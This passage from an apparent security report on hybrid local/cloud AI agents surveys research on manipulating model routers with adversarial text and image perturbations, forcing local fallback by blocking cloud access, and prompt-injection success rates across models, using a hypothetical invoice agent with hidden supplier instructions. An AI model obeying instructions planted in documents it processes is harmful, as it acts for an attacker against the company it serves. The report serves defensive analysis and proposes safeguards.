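Attackers can manipulate routers. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found that adding certain short strings of text to almost any question made routers send it to the stronger model. The answers were as good as before, so a user would notice only the higher bill. In *RerouteGuard* (2026), attackers with partial knowledge of the router succeeded nearly 90% of the time against two of the designs tested.

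Some systems send a request to the weaker model first and call the stronger one only if the weaker one's confidence seems low. Attackers can exploit this with images too. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes small changes to an image that lower the weaker model's confidence while the stronger one can still answer. The attacker doesn't need to know how the system measures confidence, and can prepare one pattern and reuse it on new images. A supplier could in principle add such a pattern to a scanned invoice.

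An attacker may also want to keep questions on the cheaper model. In *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), adding a piece of text to questions for a system of this kind lowered its accuracy from 93.5% to 76.0%. Its cost also fell, from $0.52 to $0.44, which suggests that the system kept more questions on the cheaper model and accepted its wrong answers.

These experiments used individual questions, not agents working through long tasks. How far they apply to an agent depends on what the router reads:

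- A router that chooses once per task sees only the employee's request, before the agent opens any invoice. The supplier can't influence it unless the request itself contains the supplier's text, as when an employee forwards an e-mail to the agent.
- A router that chooses at every step reacts to the local model's uncertainty, which depends on what the model has just read. Confusing text in an invoice could push the next step to the cloud, and very clear text could keep it on the device.
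- When the local model decides, the hidden line can simply tell it to consult the cloud model, or not to.

An attacker can also bypass the router, for example by blocking the connection to the cloud model. If the harness falls back automatically, as in Zhan, Li and colleagues' home system, the agent then uses the local model alone.

Sending a task to the cloud model raises the company's bill and exposes the invoices to the cloud provider, but not to the supplier. The supplier gains more from having the task sent to the local model if that model is easier to deceive.

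### Which model resists injection better

Hosted models usually resist attacks better than downloadable ones, although the gap varies widely. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions hidden in documents. Three downloadable models with 7 or 8 billion parameters followed them 84 to 90% of the time, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. In *AutoPI* (2026), Damianakis and Psounis used an attack program that adapts its text to the target model. It succeeded at least once with each of six broad classes of technique against the downloadable Qwen3.6-35B. The hosted Claude Haiku 5.5 was the most robust model they tested.

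The local models' smaller size doesn't fully explain this. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, followed planted instructions most often. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), an attack succeeded 47.0% of the time against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters but 27.1% against a Llama model of similar size. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models and found only a weak tendency for attacks to succeed less often against more capable models (attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on a general-ability test, which accounts for about 8% of the variation). Dziemian and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. A company therefore has to test the local model it plans to use.

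Weak models can also look safer than they are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used instructions found on real web pages and reports that some attacks failed only because the model produced no usable output. When the researchers supplied the pages as plain text, which is easier to process, small models followed the instructions 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4 to 3.4% for the other groups. The invoice agent's text extraction also produces plain text.

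All these studies tested models one at a time, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against a local and a cloud model working together. The success rate probably depends on how the models divide the work. If the local model only asks the cloud model for advice, it still chooses every action, so it may act on the hidden line even if the cloud model would have ignored it. If the models take turns, the line stays in the history, and the attacker needs only one of them to follow it.

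Invoices are a difficult case because they are both confidential and untrusted. The local model keeps them private, but the cloud model is usually better at resisting injection. Replacing real names and amounts with placeholders lets the cloud model plan the work without seeing them, but an instruction hidden in the invoice isn't a private value and could pass through unchanged. To guard against this, the program that restores the values could insert an invoice total only into a request to the accounting system, and refuse to restore any value in a message to an unknown address. These rules would apply whichever model wrote the request.
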